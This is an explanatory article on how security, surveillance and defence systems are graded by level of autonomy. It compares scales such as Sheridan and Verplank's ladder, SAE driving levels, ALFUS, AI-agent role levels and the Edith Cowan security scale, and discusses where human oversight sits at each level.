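# Levels of autonomy in security, surveillance and defence systems, and the risks at each level

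## What manual, automated and autonomous mean

Security, surveillance and defence systems are the sensors, cameras, locks, barriers and weapons people use to protect places, property and one another, and the software that links them. They range from a padlock and a night watchman to naval guns that track and shoot at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Engineers, buyers and governments often grade these systems by level of autonomy, which is how much of a task a system performs without a person. The level matters because the dangers change with it, from a tired watchman overlooking an intruder to a machine acting alone and hurting an innocent person before anyone knows it has started.

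A task is manual when a person does it, either unaided or using a machine only as a tool, as when a guard watches a street through binoculars. An automated system carries out choices that people made in advance, and it stops or signals for human help when something unplanned happens. An autonomous system makes choices during operation, including in situations nobody planned for.

### Four functions and four stages

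ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, sorts security technology by four functions, which are to observe, detect, control and respond. *Artificial Intelligence in Security* (Coole, Evans and Medbury, 2021), a guide from Edith Cowan University in Western Australia, uses the same four. Observing technology, mostly networked video cameras, shows an approaching threat, helps staff identify it and leaves a record for investigators. Detecting technology, such as motion sensors and X-ray scanners, picks up that someone is doing or has done something unauthorised and sends an alarm to a control room. Control means managing who enters and leaves. Response covers anything that neutralises, contains or limits the harm from an event, such as a guard on foot, a vehicle barrier or a weapon. Deciding that an event needs no immediate action also counts as a response.

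Whatever its function, a device works in four stages: sensing, processing, deciding and acting. Coole and colleagues illustrate them with a passive infrared sensor, the small white box in the corner of many offices. It receives heat radiation and emits nothing. When a warm body crosses the room, the radiation reaching the sensor changes (sensing). A circuit measures the rate of change (processing) and compares it with a pre-set value, which is all that "deciding" means here. If the rate is higher than that value, the sensor raises an alarm (acting). *UFC 4-021-02NF*, a US military standard for buildings, gives the typical trigger as a difference of 3 degrees Fahrenheit from the background.

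A face-recognition door lock looks more sophisticated but goes through the same cycle. Its camera scans the face of the person at the door, and software compares the scan with a stored template and calculates the probability that they match. If the probability reaches a threshold, the door unlocks. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of definitions from the European Union's AI Act, distinguishes biometric verification from biometric identification, and such a lock can use either. Verification compares a face with one person's earlier data, for example after an employee has tapped a card. Identification searches a database to find out who the person is, which gives the software many more chances to be wrong.

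A person can carry out any of the four stages, and a guard who compares a face with the photograph on a badge carries out all of them manually. More often, people and machines split the work. The infrared sensor raises the alarm, then someone in the control room looks at a camera picture, makes a judgement and sends a colleague. Detection at that site is automated and response is manual, so a single label for the whole site would be misleading.

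### False alarms, misses and risk

Both devices depend on a threshold that someone has to choose. A false alarm is a report of a threat that does not exist, and a miss is a failure to report a real one. On any given device, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other. If the infrared sensor is set to react to smaller changes in heat, it will detect an intruder in a thick coat, but it will also react to many things that are not intruders. A stricter match on the door lock keeps out more impostors (fewer misses) but also shuts out more employees who are allowed to enter (more false alarms).

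Security engineers often distinguish nuisance alarms from false alarms. A nuisance alarm has a real but harmless cause, such as a rabbit setting off the sensor, while a false alarm has no known cause. Either way, a guard has to walk out to the fence when there is no threat.

Misses are harder to measure than false alarms because a miss can leave no trace. Suppose a tester stages thirty intrusions and the sensor catches all thirty. A sensor that catches only 90% of intruders would pass the same test about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so the strongest claim the result supports at the usual 95% confidence level is a detection rate of about 90%. To support a claim of 97%, the tester would need 99 detections in a row. Even then, the figure would apply only to intruders as skilled as the testers, in similar surroundings.

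How much an error matters depends on its consequences. The AI Act's definition of risk, as the European Commission publishes it, combines the probability of harm with its severity. If an infrared sensor gives ten false alarms a night, a guard has to walk out to check them and gradually becomes less willing to do so. If the same sensor triggers a gun, one false alarm can kill. The sensing, processing, threshold and probability of error are the same in both cases, but the change in the acting stage makes the potential harm more severe.

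### A script or a choice

Coole and colleagues take their distinction between automated and autonomous systems from a paper about spacecraft, *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*, by Frost (2011) of NASA's Ames Research Center. In Frost's account, an automated system follows a script, which may be very elaborate, and someone has already decided every action it can take. When it meets a situation the script does not cover, it stops and "phones home". An autonomous system continues to pursue its objective and chooses a course of action itself.

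Spacecraft need this ability when events unfold in less time than a radio signal takes to travel to Earth and back. In 2004, software on NASA's Earth Observing 1 satellite registered unusual heat at Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, and detected an eruption by itself after scheduling a new observation. People had set the satellite's objective and the kinds of event to look for, so the software chose only where to look next.

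We can apply this test to the door lock. Suppose an employee comes back from the dentist with half her face bandaged. The match score falls below the threshold, the door stays shut, and she presses the intercom button to reach a guard. The lock is automated because it leaves a case its script doesn't cover to a person. An autonomous lock would try to identify her by a method nobody had specified. The lock's software may have learned to compare faces from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, but the lock is still automated because its possible actions, opening or staying shut, were set from the start.

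The infrared sensor is cruder than the automated system Frost describes. It cannot detect that a situation is outside its script, so it responds to a blast of hot air from a heating vent as it would to a burglar, and only the guard who checks the alarm can tell the two apart.

A machine can be autonomous in some tasks but not in others. Frost gives the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that works out the shape of a room, steers around obstacles and decides when to recharge without help. But it has to call its owner when it gets stuck or its brushes need cleaning. Frost judged it marginally autonomous and not intelligent.

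Outside Frost's paper, writers use these terms inconsistently. According to Coole and colleagues, many commercial products labelled "fully autonomous" are scripted machines that stop and ask for assistance in an unknown situation. They call this "machine autonomy" and keep "intelligent autonomy" for systems that can write or modify their own script. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for members of the UK Parliament, warns that people sometimes use the key terms interchangeably. Parr, in *An Introduction to Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from King's College London, quotes a definition of automation as the use of machines and computers that operate without needing human control. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, define autonomy in nearly the same way, as,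 in its simplest form, a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Frost's definition has the advantage that a buyer can check it by asking what the product does in a situation its designers did not plan for.

### Why a clever machine need not be an autonomous one

Scharre and Horowitz, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue that people use "autonomy" to mean three different things: how much control a person keeps, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. Any of these can change without the others, so a higher level of autonomy does not necessarily mean a more intelligent machine.

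Their simplest example compares a landmine with a toaster. Both work by a simple mechanical switch, and no person has a part in what either does once it is set going, so they are alike in complexity and human control. They differ enormously in risk, because a toaster makes toast and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. The landmine also shows that Frost's distinction does not cover whether anyone can intervene, since a mine follows a very short script and makes no choices, yet nobody can stop it.

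Sophisticated devices with little autonomy are also common. Fierce Electronics' *PIR Detectors for Security* explains that some infrared sensors constantly average the background noise and adjust their own alarm threshold, which reduces nuisance alarms from wind and moving vegetation. Such a sensor is more sophisticated than one with a fixed threshold, but it only raises an alarm, and a person handles everything after that. Adding functions does not raise the level of autonomy either. Coole and colleagues note that a device that performs many specific tasks at once may look more intelligent than it is, because intelligence depends on how complex and integrated its decisions are.

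Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) reach a similar view about software in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that carries out tasks for a user. They treat its autonomy as a design choice by the developer, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have a lot if it does large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. A chapter in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), edited by Nehal Bhuta and colleagues, divides autonomy instead into independence, cognitive skills and cognitive architecture, but also finds that a system can have very different levels of each.

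Scharre (2015) calls "full autonomy" a meaningless term in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*. A self-driving car drives itself, but its passenger picks the destination. This is a good objection to grading a whole machine with one number, but a much weaker objection to grading a named task, such as locking a gate or firing at a drone. A level of autonomy is informative only when it is given for a named task.

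### Where the person stands

Suppose a camera on a perimeter fence triggers an alert for a person at two in the morning. The security system can lock the site's gates, and a guard sits in the control room. Designers can give that guard four different roles.

| Form of human involvement | What the system does | If the guard does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Shows the guard the picture and waits for a yes | The gates stay open |
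| Veto window | Gives notice that it will lock the gates in 20 seconds, then does so unless the guard cancels | The gates lock after 20 seconds |
| Override after action | Locks the gates at once and informs the guard, who can unlock them | The gates stay locked |
| Human out of the loop | Locks the gates at once, and nobody has any means of stopping it while it acts | The guard's conduct makes no difference |

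The right-hand column matters most because guards doze, leave the room or have six other alarms on the screen. When the system needs approval before it acts, a correct detection that the guard overlooks is close to a miss. An inattentive guard can also let a false alarm operate the gates if the system acts unless someone vetoes it in time. Even a guard's approval means little if the guard barely looked at the picture, which is more likely because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

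Military writers use fewer terms. Scharre and Horowitz define a human as "in the loop" when the machine stops and waits for input before it continues, "on the loop" when the machine works alone while a person monitors it and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene. "On the loop" thus covers both vetoing an action before it happens and overriding it afterwards. For a gate the difference is small, because a guard can unlock it again. For a gun it can decide whether someone dies, because a veto can prevent the first shot, whereas an override can at best prevent the second. The Edith Cowan scale, an eleven-level scale that Coole and colleagues built for security technology, therefore puts the two on separate levels.

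The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology notes that a single system may have several operating modes that need different amounts of human input. For example, the same fence camera could require a person's approval before acting by day, but at night act unless a person vetoes it within a set time.

A system's technical capacity is the highest level of autonomy at which it can run, and its authorised level is the level at which rules or orders allow it to run. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares a system with a gap between the two to an employee who could do a job alone but must still ask first. Armed drones had this gap in 2022, when the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reported that the technology for uncrewed weapons to make firing decisions existed but that a human still authorised the shot, apart from rare and contested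 reports of exceptions.

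## How scales of autonomy are built

Designers build scales of autonomy in three ways. They rank a whole task on a single ladder, grade each stage of the task separately, or add ratings for the difficulty of the mission and the surroundings. The same number can mean different things on different scales. For example, a level 4 machine on the oldest ladder only gives advice, whereas a level 4 car drives itself.

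### One ladder for the whole task

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation, in which a person at the surface operates a machine on the seabed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces the tradition of graded scales back to it. *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (National Academies, 2020) lists the levels in a version by the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets standards for ships.

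| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
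| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

For the guard at the fence gate, level 5 is approval before action and level 6 is a veto window. Level 7 resembles override after action, but it requires only that the computer tell the guard what it did, not that the guard be able to unlock the gate. From level 7 up, the levels differ mainly in what the computer tells the person and do not specify whether the person can stop it, so a gun at level 8 with an emergency switch may well be safer than a gun at level 7 without one.

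The scale also leaves out sensing. A guard who spots an intruder through binoculars and a guard who gets an alert from a camera are both at level 1 if they choose their response unaided.

SAE J3016, the car industry's standard, has six levels. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings. At level 1 the car gives basic help, such as keeping to its lane. A level 2 car can steer, accelerate and brake in limited situations while the driver stays fully alert. A level 3 car takes full control under certain conditions but needs a driver who can take over within a set time. At level 4 nobody has to pay attention as long as the car stays within the conditions it was built for, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere.

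This ladder measures both the driver's duties and the range of conditions in which the system works. The driver's duties shrink from constant watching at level 2 to none at level 4, and level 5 only widens the range of conditions. Sheridan and Verplank's ladder does not include conditions, so a gate controller that works only on clear nights could have the same level as one that also works in fog.

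*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) adapts the driving levels to penetration testing, in which specialists attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. For each level, it lists which of four tasks the software performs by itself: planning, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them and mitigating them. At level 0 a person works without any tools, which Mayoral-Vilches considers impossible in practice, and at level 1 the tools only carry out commands. At level 2 a language model helps with the planning. Level 3 software also scans for weaknesses and exploits them. Level 4 software does all four tasks under some human oversight, and level 5 software would do them in any conditions without oversight.

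The list of tasks therefore gives only four patterns for six levels, because levels 0 and 1 look the same, as do levels 4 and 5. Levels 4 and 5 differ in supervision and the range of conditions, neither of which a buyer can see in a list of features.

A system's level of autonomy can depend on which task is being rated, as it does for XBOW, a penetration-testing program. In 2025 XBOW topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a website through which companies reward people for reporting security flaws. Its maker called it fully autonomous, but the company's security team reviewed its reports before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches counts that review as human involvement and places XBOW at levels 3 to 4. However, the team reviewed the reports after XBOW had already carried out the attacks, so the program needed approval to submit a report but had much more freedom when probing a website.

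Other writers on cyber security divide autonomy differently. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) has four modes: manual, assisted, augmented and autonomous. In *CAI Fluency*, Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues (2025) group levels 0 to 5 into three overlapping modes, so level 2 counts as both "automation" and "augmentation".

A scale may rank something other than autonomy. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has four degrees of autonomy for ships. At the second degree, people control the ship remotely with seafarers on board, and at the third they control it remotely with nobody on board. A person is in control at both degrees, so the only difference is whether seafarers are on board.

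### A grade for each stage

*Software System Safety Handbook* (Alberico, Bozarth and colleagues, 1999), a manual for the US armed forces, describes an exercise that went wrong. A vehicle was carrying practice missiles on one side and live missiles on the other, with a radar between them. The operator tracked a friendly aircraft playing the target and pressed release to simulate firing a practice missile. But the radar was blocking the practice missile's view of the aircraft, so the software had switched to a live missile with a clear view, without alerting the operator. The live missile launched and exploded close to the aircraft, whose pilot had begun evasive manoeuvres.

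This system would appear to rank safely low on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, because the vehicle fired nothing until a person pressed a button. However, the system fired a different shot from the one the operator had approved. The machine had made part of the decision, even though a person performed the acting stage.

The handbook requires developers to rule out "silent mode changes", which put a system into a different safety-related state without the operator knowing. It also requires at least two separate operator actions to start anything hazardous. The second rule alone might not have helped here, because an operator who believes the missile is a dummy would still perform the required actions.

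In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model that can represent such a case. They divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, which correspond to sensing, processing, deciding and acting. Each stage is graded separately, so a system gets four grades instead of one. An airport scanner that highlights a suspicious shape in a suitcase would have high grades for sensing and processing but low grades for deciding and acting, because an officer chooses whether to open the suitcase and then opens it.

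NASA engineers applied the same idea to crewed spacecraft. Ryan Proud and Jeremy Hart presented FLOAAT, the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool, in 2005. It divides each function of the spacecraft into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Designers answer a questionnaire about the function, and their answers determine how much of it to give to the computer. The aim is to find a suitable level of autonomy for each function, which may be low.

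Profiles are harder to rank than levels. If each of the four stages has ten grades, there are 10,000 possible profiles. One system is clearly more autonomous than another only if its grade is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. The airport scanner and a gate that locks when someone presses a distant button cannot be ranked, because the scanner does more of the sensing and the gate does more of the acting.

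Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, made the comparison easier in 2019 by allowing only five combinations, which the National Academies reproduce. At the middle degree, the system starts an action but a person has the authority to decide. At the top two degrees, the system performs every stage, and the only difference is how much information the system gives people. None of the five combines a machine that decides with a person who acts, so the scale does not cover the missile launch.

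Even four separate grades may be too few to describe that launch, because the operator chose the target while the software selected the missile, and both choices belong to the deciding stage. An accurate description needs a grade for each choice that can cause harm.

### Adding the mission and the surroundings

Two patrol robots that each work for an hour without help are equally independent of people, even if one has a much harder job. One might circle an empty car park while the other follows a suspect through a crowded railway station.

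The ALFUS framework (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed with experts from government and industry, separates these things into three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2007) examines how the framework's measures might apply to homeland security and defence, including their use in setting requirements and assessing risk. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) quotes the framework's developers as saying that autonomy "cannot be separated from its context".

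The framework also names four modes of operation: remote control, teleoperation, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. In remote control the operator watches the machine directly, while in teleoperation the operator relies on its sensors. A fully autonomous machine completes its mission without human intervention, but only "within a defined scope".

Three separate axes show that a machine may be independent because its job is easy, which a ladder or a profile of stages cannot show. Combining the scores loses this information. Suppose assessors score each axis from 0 to 10 and take the average. A robot in an empty car park might score 10 for human independence and 1 on each of the other axes. A robot in a crowded station that often asks for help might score 2, 5 and 5. Both average 4, although the first works alone and the second rarely does. ALFUS also does not measure how severe an error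 would be.

### The case against levels

Military planners have also used autonomy scales as roadmaps, making each higher level the next goal for a vehicle. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, argues that this was a mistake. In slides on the report, the board recommended that the Pentagon "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". One reason, Scharre explains, was that different writers rarely agree on the levels.

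Sheridan's levels describe how a person and a machine share the work at a given moment. The Board thought planners had misread them as steps of increasing difficulty and had assigned a whole vehicle to one step. During a mission, the division of work keeps changing, and several functions run at once. A drone may hold its course by itself while a person points its camera, and later land without help.

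According to the Board, levels also lead to bad designs. A team trying to reach a level concentrates on what the computer can do and neglects the displays that let operators check what it is doing. When something unforeseen happens, the armed forces have to compensate with extra staff. The Board added that levels feed fears of unbounded autonomy. It argued that people supervise every system to some degree, just as no soldier is fully autonomous, but this is not true of landmines, which work without supervision once laid.

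The Board wanted designers to examine a system in three ways instead of using levels. They would ask whose decisions it supports, from the pilot of one aircraft to a commander who assigns dozens of them. They would ask how people and software exchange roles across launch, mission and return. They would also weigh five trade-offs that can cancel the benefits of autonomy, such as the one between doing an expected job perfectly and coping with a surprise.

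The Board's example of that trade-off is drone surveillance. Planners had expected 20 patrol orbits, but demand grew to 85 around the clock, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. This is good evidence that "unmanned" aircraft can need a lot of people, but weak evidence against levels, because demand could have outgrown the plan whatever scale the planners used. The Board's direct evidence against levels came from what its members had seen of the armed services' efforts to define them. Its chapter on the subject gives no figure for the time or money lost.

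Bradshaw and colleagues went further in 2013 and, according to Pittman's summary, regarded discrete levels as meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. Williams recommends a milder remedy in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre. The chapter would replace the term "autonomous system" with "system with autonomous functions", which makes people say which functions they mean.

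### Why people still use them

In November 2012, four months after the Board's report, the Pentagon returned to categories with a directive that sorts weapons partly by whether a human operator selects the targets. A rule has to draw a line between cases, which an account of how people and machines work together does not provide.

In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) uses the driving standard to argue for autonomy levels. Regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers all understand what "level 2" requires of a driver, which helps them set expectations and settle liability. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, proposes six similar levels for AI agents, with stricter controls at higher levels. A business owner could approve an agent that asks before every action, and a yearly review might be enough. An agent that works with minimal supervision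 would need senior executives' consent and perhaps a weekly review.

His scale includes a form of approval that Sheridan and Verplank's ladder lacks. At level 2, a person approves a whole plan and the agent then carries out every step. A guard might approve "secure the north side", and the system would then lock six gates without asking again. This saves time, but the guard may not have considered the effect of locking each gate. At level 3, the agent decides for itself within limits that people can set for each class of action.

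Levels also help buyers. A contract can set the level for locking a gate at approval before action, and an inspector can test whether the system waits for approval. Reavis insists that software must enforce such a limit. A written policy that forbids an agent from touching live systems does not protect them if the agent still has access.

Much of the dispute disappears when a level applies to one function at one time. The UK Marine Industries Alliance, which has six levels of control for uncrewed vessels, accepts that functions aboard the same vessel may have different levels. The International Maritime Organization accepts that a ship may change its degree of autonomy during a voyage. This resolves the Board's objection to grading whole vehicles, but not its objection to roadmaps, because a higher number still looks like progress. Reavis leaves open how one agent could have several levels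 without making the scheme unwieldy.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng and colleagues define their levels by what is left for the user to do.

| Level and role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request and suggests next steps | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks | Edit the plan and take over any task |
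| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs consent | Supply passwords, approve or refuse |
| 5. Observer | Does everything alone | Read the activity log and switch the agent off |

These roles describe the middle of the range better than Sheridan and Verplank's ladder does. If a patrol robot is heading for a stairwell, a guard acting as a collaborator can take the controls, while a guard acting as a consultant may only be able to send it a message.

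The names of these roles can be misleading, however. An approver approves only the actions that the user or the agent has marked as important, and Feng and colleagues recognise that an agent may fail to identify those actions reliably. An observer still has an off-switch, so level 5 is not the same as human out of the loop. The scheme has no role for a veto window. The word "consultant" is also ambiguous. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user is the consultant and the agent leads, but on an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, included in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the AI is the consultant and waits for someone to call on it.

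More importantly for security, the "user" in Feng and colleagues' scale may be another AI agent. An approver could be a second program that accepts whatever the first one proposes, so the level alone does not guarantee human supervision.

The roles also don't account for the damage an agent can do. Liu and colleagues therefore combine the roles with twelve dimensions of risk, including how reversible the agent's actions are and how many people an error could affect. An agent with the top score on any one dimension goes into the high-risk tier, whatever its other scores. An agent whose user has the observer role goes into that tier automatically.

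Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate with given tools and surroundings. A change to either would require a new certificate. To find the level, testers would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it failed, they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passed. The level would depend on how much help the agent needed to pass.

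This test is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. An incompetent agent designed to act without asking permission would fail when working alone and so receive a low level. A security buyer who took that level to mean the agent would wait for approval would be mistaken.

Testing of this kind also requires access to the system, which a guard watching an unfamiliar drone does not have. Pittman outlines a method for such cases. An observer would record the drone's actions, compare them with those of a human pilot, and count the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. More changes would mean a higher level of autonomy. But this count does not measure how much the drone depends on a person. A drone flown by an erratic human pilot could score as highly autonomous, and one flown by software that imitates a good pilot could score close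 to manual.

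## An eleven-level scale for security technology

The Security Technology Intelligent Autonomy Scale, or Edith Cowan scale, ranks autonomy in eleven levels and describes sensing, processing, deciding and acting at each level. Coole and colleagues published it in May 2021 as an appendix to their guide for security managers, who can use it to identify a product's level of autonomy and consider the risks that come with it.

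They also wanted to connect autonomy with kinds of artificial intelligence, which they thought earlier scales had failed to do. Narrow AI performs a specific task, such as telling a person from an animal in a video. Broad AI combines two or more narrow systems to carry out a whole process, as a self-driving car does. General AI would do intellectual work as well as a person can. The scale starts with no AI at level 1 and reaches general AI only at level 11.

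### Who does what at each level

| Level and band | Sensing | Processing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Manual | Person, with system as backup | Person, with system as backup | Person, with system as a tool | Person, with system as backup |
| 3. Integrated | System; shows everything, unsorted | System analyses, person interprets | Both; the person's result takes priority | System, after a person approves |
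| 4. Integrated | System; shows everything, highlights what is relevant | System analyses, person interprets | Both; the system's result takes priority | System, unless a person intervenes within a fixed time |
| 5. Automated | System; shows filtered information | System, with person as backup | System; shows all results and reasons | System, unless a person intervenes within a time that depends on the situation |
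| 6. Automated | System; shows filtered and prioritised information | System; shows all results | System; shows a shortlist with reasons | System at once; informs a person, who can override |
| 7. Semi-autonomous | System; shows only the status of commands | System; shows results only in set circumstances | System; shows a shortlist without reasons | System at once; informs a person only in some circumstances, but allows an override |
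| 8. Semi-autonomous | System; shows information on request | System; shows results on request | System; shows no results | System; allows no human interaction |
| 9. Autonomous | System | System; shows no results | System; shows results on request | System; informs a person afterwards |
| 10. Autonomous | System | System | System; shows no results | System; no human intervention |
| 11. Post-autonomous | System | System; adapts its own methods | System; writes its own rules | System |

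The original has two more columns, one for setting the mission beforehand and one for reviewing it afterwards. They are blank except at level 11, where the system does both. Readers have to assume that people set the missions at the ten lower levels.

Work passes from people to the machine at different levels in different columns. The system takes over most of the sensing and analysis at level 3, but a person remains responsible for interpreting the data until level 5. Level 4 is awkward because a guard is responsible for interpreting the camera pictures, yet if she and the software disagree about what to do, the software's answer takes priority unless she steps in before the time runs out.

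The guard also gets less information as the level rises. At level 5 she sees every result and the reasons for the decision. At level 6 she sees a shortlist with reasons, and at level 7 a shortlist without them. She can still reverse a decision at level 7, but without being told why the system made it.

### When a person can stop the system

The acting column matters most for safety because it shows whether a person can prevent or undo a mistake. At level 3, a person must approve an action before the system takes it, while at levels 4 and 5 they have a limited time to veto it. At levels 6 and 7, they can only override the action after it happens, and level 8 allows no human interaction.

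Levels that share a form of control can still differ in practice. At level 4 the veto window has a preset length, while at level 5 its length depends on the situation. A fixed window of 20 seconds could be too long when a thief is running towards an open door and needlessly short when he is still a kilometre away. At level 6 the system always informs the person after acting, while at level 7 it does so only if the context requires it. This makes the override less useful at level 7, because a guard can't reverse an action she doesn't know about.

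The band names don't show these differences. "Integrated" covers both approval before action and a veto window. "Automated" covers both a veto window and an override after action, and "semi-autonomous" covers systems that a person can override and systems that nobody can. A buyer who knows only that a product is "automated" therefore doesn't know whether a guard can stop it before it acts. If the product can injure people, the buyer needs to know its level number as well as its band name.

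### An intruder at the fence

Suppose someone climbs the fence around a freight depot at two in the morning. The depot has forty cameras, motorised inner gates and one guard.

At level 1, the guard herself has to notice the climber, perhaps while walking along the fence with a torch. She judges that he is a thief, decides to close the gates and closes them by hand. If she is at the far end of the depot, he gets in unnoticed.

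At level 3, the pictures from all forty cameras reach her screens in no particular order. Software analyses the movement at the north fence and proposes locking the gates. She still has to work out what the movement means, and her interpretation overrides the software's analysis. The gates stay open unless she approves the proposal, even if she is away from her screens.

A level 5 system filters out the quiet cameras, interprets the movement as an intrusion and decides to lock the gates. It shows the guard its reasons, such as a human figure on the fence at an hour when no delivery is due. It then locks the gates unless she intervenes in time, and might give her forty seconds if the climber is far from them or ten if he is close.

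At level 7, the gates lock immediately. The guard's screen shows that a command has run and lists a few options, but gives no reasons. She gets a separate notice only if the programmers decided that locking the gates at night was worth reporting. She can unlock them, but first she has to find out why they locked.

A level 10 system directs the whole operation. It locks the gates and might also send a drone to follow the climber. It shows the guard no results and gives her no way to intervene, so she may not learn of the intrusion until she hears the drone.

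The climber might instead be an electrician who has come to repair a power fault and has forgotten her pass. The guard knows her, so at level 1 the guard lets her in, and at level 3 the guard refuses to lock the gates. At level 5 the guard has perhaps ten seconds to recognise her face on a dark picture. At level 7 the electrician is shut between the fence and the gates until the guard releases her, and at level 10 the guard cannot release her. Higher levels make a guard's absence less useful to a thief, but they also limit how much an attentive guard can help the electrician.

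### How the researchers made the scale

Coole led a team of six at Edith Cowan University, and the ASIS Foundation, a non-profit affiliate of ASIS International, published the results. Coole and colleagues describe three phases in the executive summary. They first systematically reviewed the literature on artificial intelligence (AI) and security technology. A focus group of specialists in both fields then checked the findings and helped locate AI within the control systems of modern buildings. In the last phase, the team interviewed experts about opportunities and risks, and drew on all three phases to develop the scale.

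The conference paper *Artificial intelligence in security technologies* (Evans and Coole, 2021) calls the scale novel, but most of the scale's wording is older. Levels 1 to 8 closely follow a table for a crewed spacecraft in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, by the NASA engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski. At level 3 of both scales, the machine "executes decision after human approval". Evans and Coole, of Edith Cowan University, credited their sources, Proud and Hart's later paper on FLOAAT and Chang's 2014 master's thesis about drones. Their additions include the security vocabulary, the names of the bands and the levels above 8.

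Borrowing a worked-out scale was reasonable, but it brought in assumptions from spaceflight. The NASA engineers were designing software to manage the flight of a vehicle with trained operators. Such software has to handle faults and surprises, but not usually an opponent who studies its reactions. A thief can shake the depot fence every night for a week to learn how long the veto window lasts. The eight borrowed levels don't distinguish a system that withstands this kind of probing from one that doesn't.

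The Edith Cowan guide also departs from NASA's function-by-function grading by attaching its risk questions to a single band for each product, though it keeps the separate columns. Proud and colleagues warned that a 5 for acting does not have the same costs or training requirements as a 5 for analysis. An early version of their questionnaire combined all the answers into a single level, which they came to see as a major flaw because the answers covered both how far people would trust a computer with a function and whether automating it was worth the money. The guide's single band reintroduces part of this problem.

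An infrared sensor, for example, could fall into two bands, depending on the task being graded. If the task is to raise an alarm, the sensor does so without anyone's approval, so its acting stage is at least level 6. If the task is to defend against burglars, a guard has to respond, so the acting stage is level 1 or 2.

The method can support the modest claim that the scale gives security managers a vocabulary grounded in earlier research. The team picked the focus group for its members' expertise, which is a sensible way to check terms but does not show what the whole industry thinks. Agreement among experts also does not prove that two inspectors would give the same product the same level. Researchers could test this by asking several inspectors to rate the same twenty products separately and comparing the results. The executive summary and the guide report no such trial, and no measurements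 of whether accidents become more frequent or more serious from one level to the next.

### Where real products stood in 2021

The experts also placed types of security technology on the scale. Their placements are in the full 300-page report by Coole and colleagues, which ASIS International gives free to its members. The public guide instead sorts products by computing technique, which gives only a rough idea of their autonomy.

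Most products used narrow AI. Motion sensors, card readers and the hardware of vehicle barriers followed fixed rules, while face recognition and video analysis relied on probabilities. Coole and colleagues found machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, in video surveillance, biometric systems, acoustic detectors, and the analysis and management of drones and robots. Even there it was elementary, because the systems relied only on data people had given them and could not interpret anything unfamiliar. The team found no general AI in any security product, so level 11 was empty.

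According to the executive summary, drones and autonomous weapons looked like exceptions because people perceived general AI in them, but they were combining several narrow abilities. A drone that follows a moving car around a building may seem to understand a chase when it is only detecting a shape, predicting its path and avoiding walls. The paper also judged that no commercially available security product could yet use force autonomously, but expected military competition to change this.

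Security robots fit the same pattern. An article from ASIS International describes robots that patrol set routes and report anomalies, and says that some ability to intervene is only beginning to appear. Such a robot might grade highly for steering itself around a car park but low for dealing with a burglar, since a person has to respond to its report. The experts' overall conclusion, that security technology had little capacity for intelligent decisions, is plausible for 2021. It does not mean that every product was under close human control, because a simple device such as a landmine can have a high level of autonomy.

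### Where the levels conflict

Levels 8 and 9 are in the wrong order. At level 8 the system shows no results of its decisions and allows no human interaction when it acts. At level 9, which is meant to be more autonomous, it shows those results on request and informs a person after acting. The mistake probably comes from the NASA scale, where level 8 was the top and the computer had complete responsibility. The Edith Cowan team added three levels above it without giving any control back to people at level 8.

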